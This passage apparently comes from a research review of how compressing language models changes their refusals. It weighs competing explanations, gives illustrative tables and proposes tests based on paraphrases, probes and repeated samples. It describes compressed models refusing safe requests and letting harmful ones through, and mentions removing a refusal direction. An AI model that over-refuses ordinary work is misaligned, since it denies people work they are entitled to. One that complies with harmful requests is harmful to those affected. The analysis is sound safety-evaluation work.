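Du and colleagues conclude that compressed models overfit to shortcuts, but their results don't show that the shortcuts became stronger. Accuracy would also fall where a shortcut points to the wrong answer if compression weakened the model's use of relevant evidence and left its reliance on the shortcut unchanged. Du and colleagues also pruned BERT while training it on the task, so it could learn new shortcuts, which a finished chat model can't do when its weights are only rounded.

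The word-replacement experiments could settle the question for refusals if researchers ran them on the same model before and after compression. They would need to compare prompts with similar starting refusal rates, because any change has more effect on a borderline prompt.

### One shared score or several steps

A model's refusals may not depend on one shared score, even if its internal information about harm is damaged. Suppose the model first judges whether a request is harmful and then decides whether to refuse. The table compares damage to the first step alone with separate damage to each step.

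| | Original | Recognition damaged | Both steps damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests judged harmful | 98% | 80% | 75% |
| Safe requests judged harmful | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Refused if judged harmful | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Refused if judged safe | 3% | 3% | 20% |
| **Harmful requests refused** | 95% | 78% | 78% |
| **Safe requests refused** | 5% | 22% | 22% |

In the last column, the model classifies a quarter of harmful requests as safe, which causes most of its false compliance. It rarely classifies a safe request as harmful, but it refuses a fifth of the requests it classifies as safe. A reader who saw only the replies couldn't tell this model from the one with damaged recognition.

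Poor comprehension could make a model both refuse safe requests and comply with harmful ones. Akinode and colleagues point out that a model may refuse a benign request in an African language because it didn't understand the request. If it also complies with a harmful request because it fails to recognise harm in that language, both errors have the same cause but arise at different steps.

Researchers can often raise or lower refusals with a single direction, but this doesn't show that the refusals depend on a shared score. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, removing the direction for safety refusals left models still refusing roughly 30 to 50 per cent of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities. Adding any of the study's directions had much the same effect, so several causes may lead to refusal through a common final stage. Intervening at that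 stage doesn't show which of those causes operated.

### Telling the explanations apart

One test is whether the flipped prompts were close to the original model's threshold. According to Kaya's summary of a study by Razan and Shivam (2026), 4-bit rounding mainly broke the refusals that were weakest in the original model, measured at the first token of the reply. It also caused more flips than would be expected from random noise. Shewale and colleagues found a related pattern in three chat models used as judges. The shares of close comparisons were 33, 55 and 90 per cent, and the corresponding shares of flipped choices were 6.4, 8.0 and 37.6 per cent.

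Flips near the threshold can have causes other than noise, though. In Khan and Tiwari's encoder, small margins predicted flips whether compression mostly shifted, scattered or shrank the margins. Requests with smaller margins are also the ones that flip in the cue model. With a = 3 and b = 1, the two kinds of request that later flip are 1 away from the threshold, and the other two are 2 away. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to compare prompts with equal margins but different wording.

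Some flips don't start near the threshold. For Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned models, the original model's scores were poor predictors of which harmful requests would get through (AUROC 0.45 to 0.68).

Paraphrasing the requests tests the role of wording more directly. If rounding errors are independent across paraphrases, they should average out, and the majority decision over many paraphrases should match the original model's. If the compressed model relies on alarming words, removing them should reduce refusals of safe requests, however the rest is phrased. The original model needs the same test, because Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found that uncompressed models also change their decisions with the wording.

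A probe can miss noise that enters after the layer or token it reads, so a successful probe doesn't rule out noise in the final score.

Repeated samples show whether a decision is close to the threshold, since a borderline prompt should receive both refusals and answers when the software samples words at random. The rounding errors are the same in every sample because they are fixed in a build's weights, so testing whether particular errors matter requires several altered copies, such as Kaya's.

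Under the account with separate damage in the table, the model has the same faults as in the example above. It overlooks some harmful requests, and it refuses some safe ones because it understands them poorly.

| Account | Flips near the threshold | Paraphrases | Probes for harm | Repeated samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in one score | Both kinds of flip are most common at small margins | Any rewording can change the decision, but the majority matches the original model's | Separation falls after the point where noise enters | Flipped prompts often get both refusals and answers |
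| Opposite threshold moves | Flips lie between the old and new thresholds, all in one direction within a topic or style | Rewording matters mainly if it changes the topic or style | Separation within each topic or style is unchanged | Decisions vary only near the new thresholds |
| Cruder cues | Flips occur where wording and harm disagree, often at small margins | Removing alarming words reduces false refusals; adding them reduces false compliance | Harm is still readable from the request | Most flipped prompts get the same decision each time |
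| Separate damage to recognition and action | No single margin predicts both kinds of flip | Clearer wording reduces false refusals; removing alarming words does not | Harm is less readable in the harmful requests answered; the safe requests refused still look safe | One error may be consistent and the other variable |
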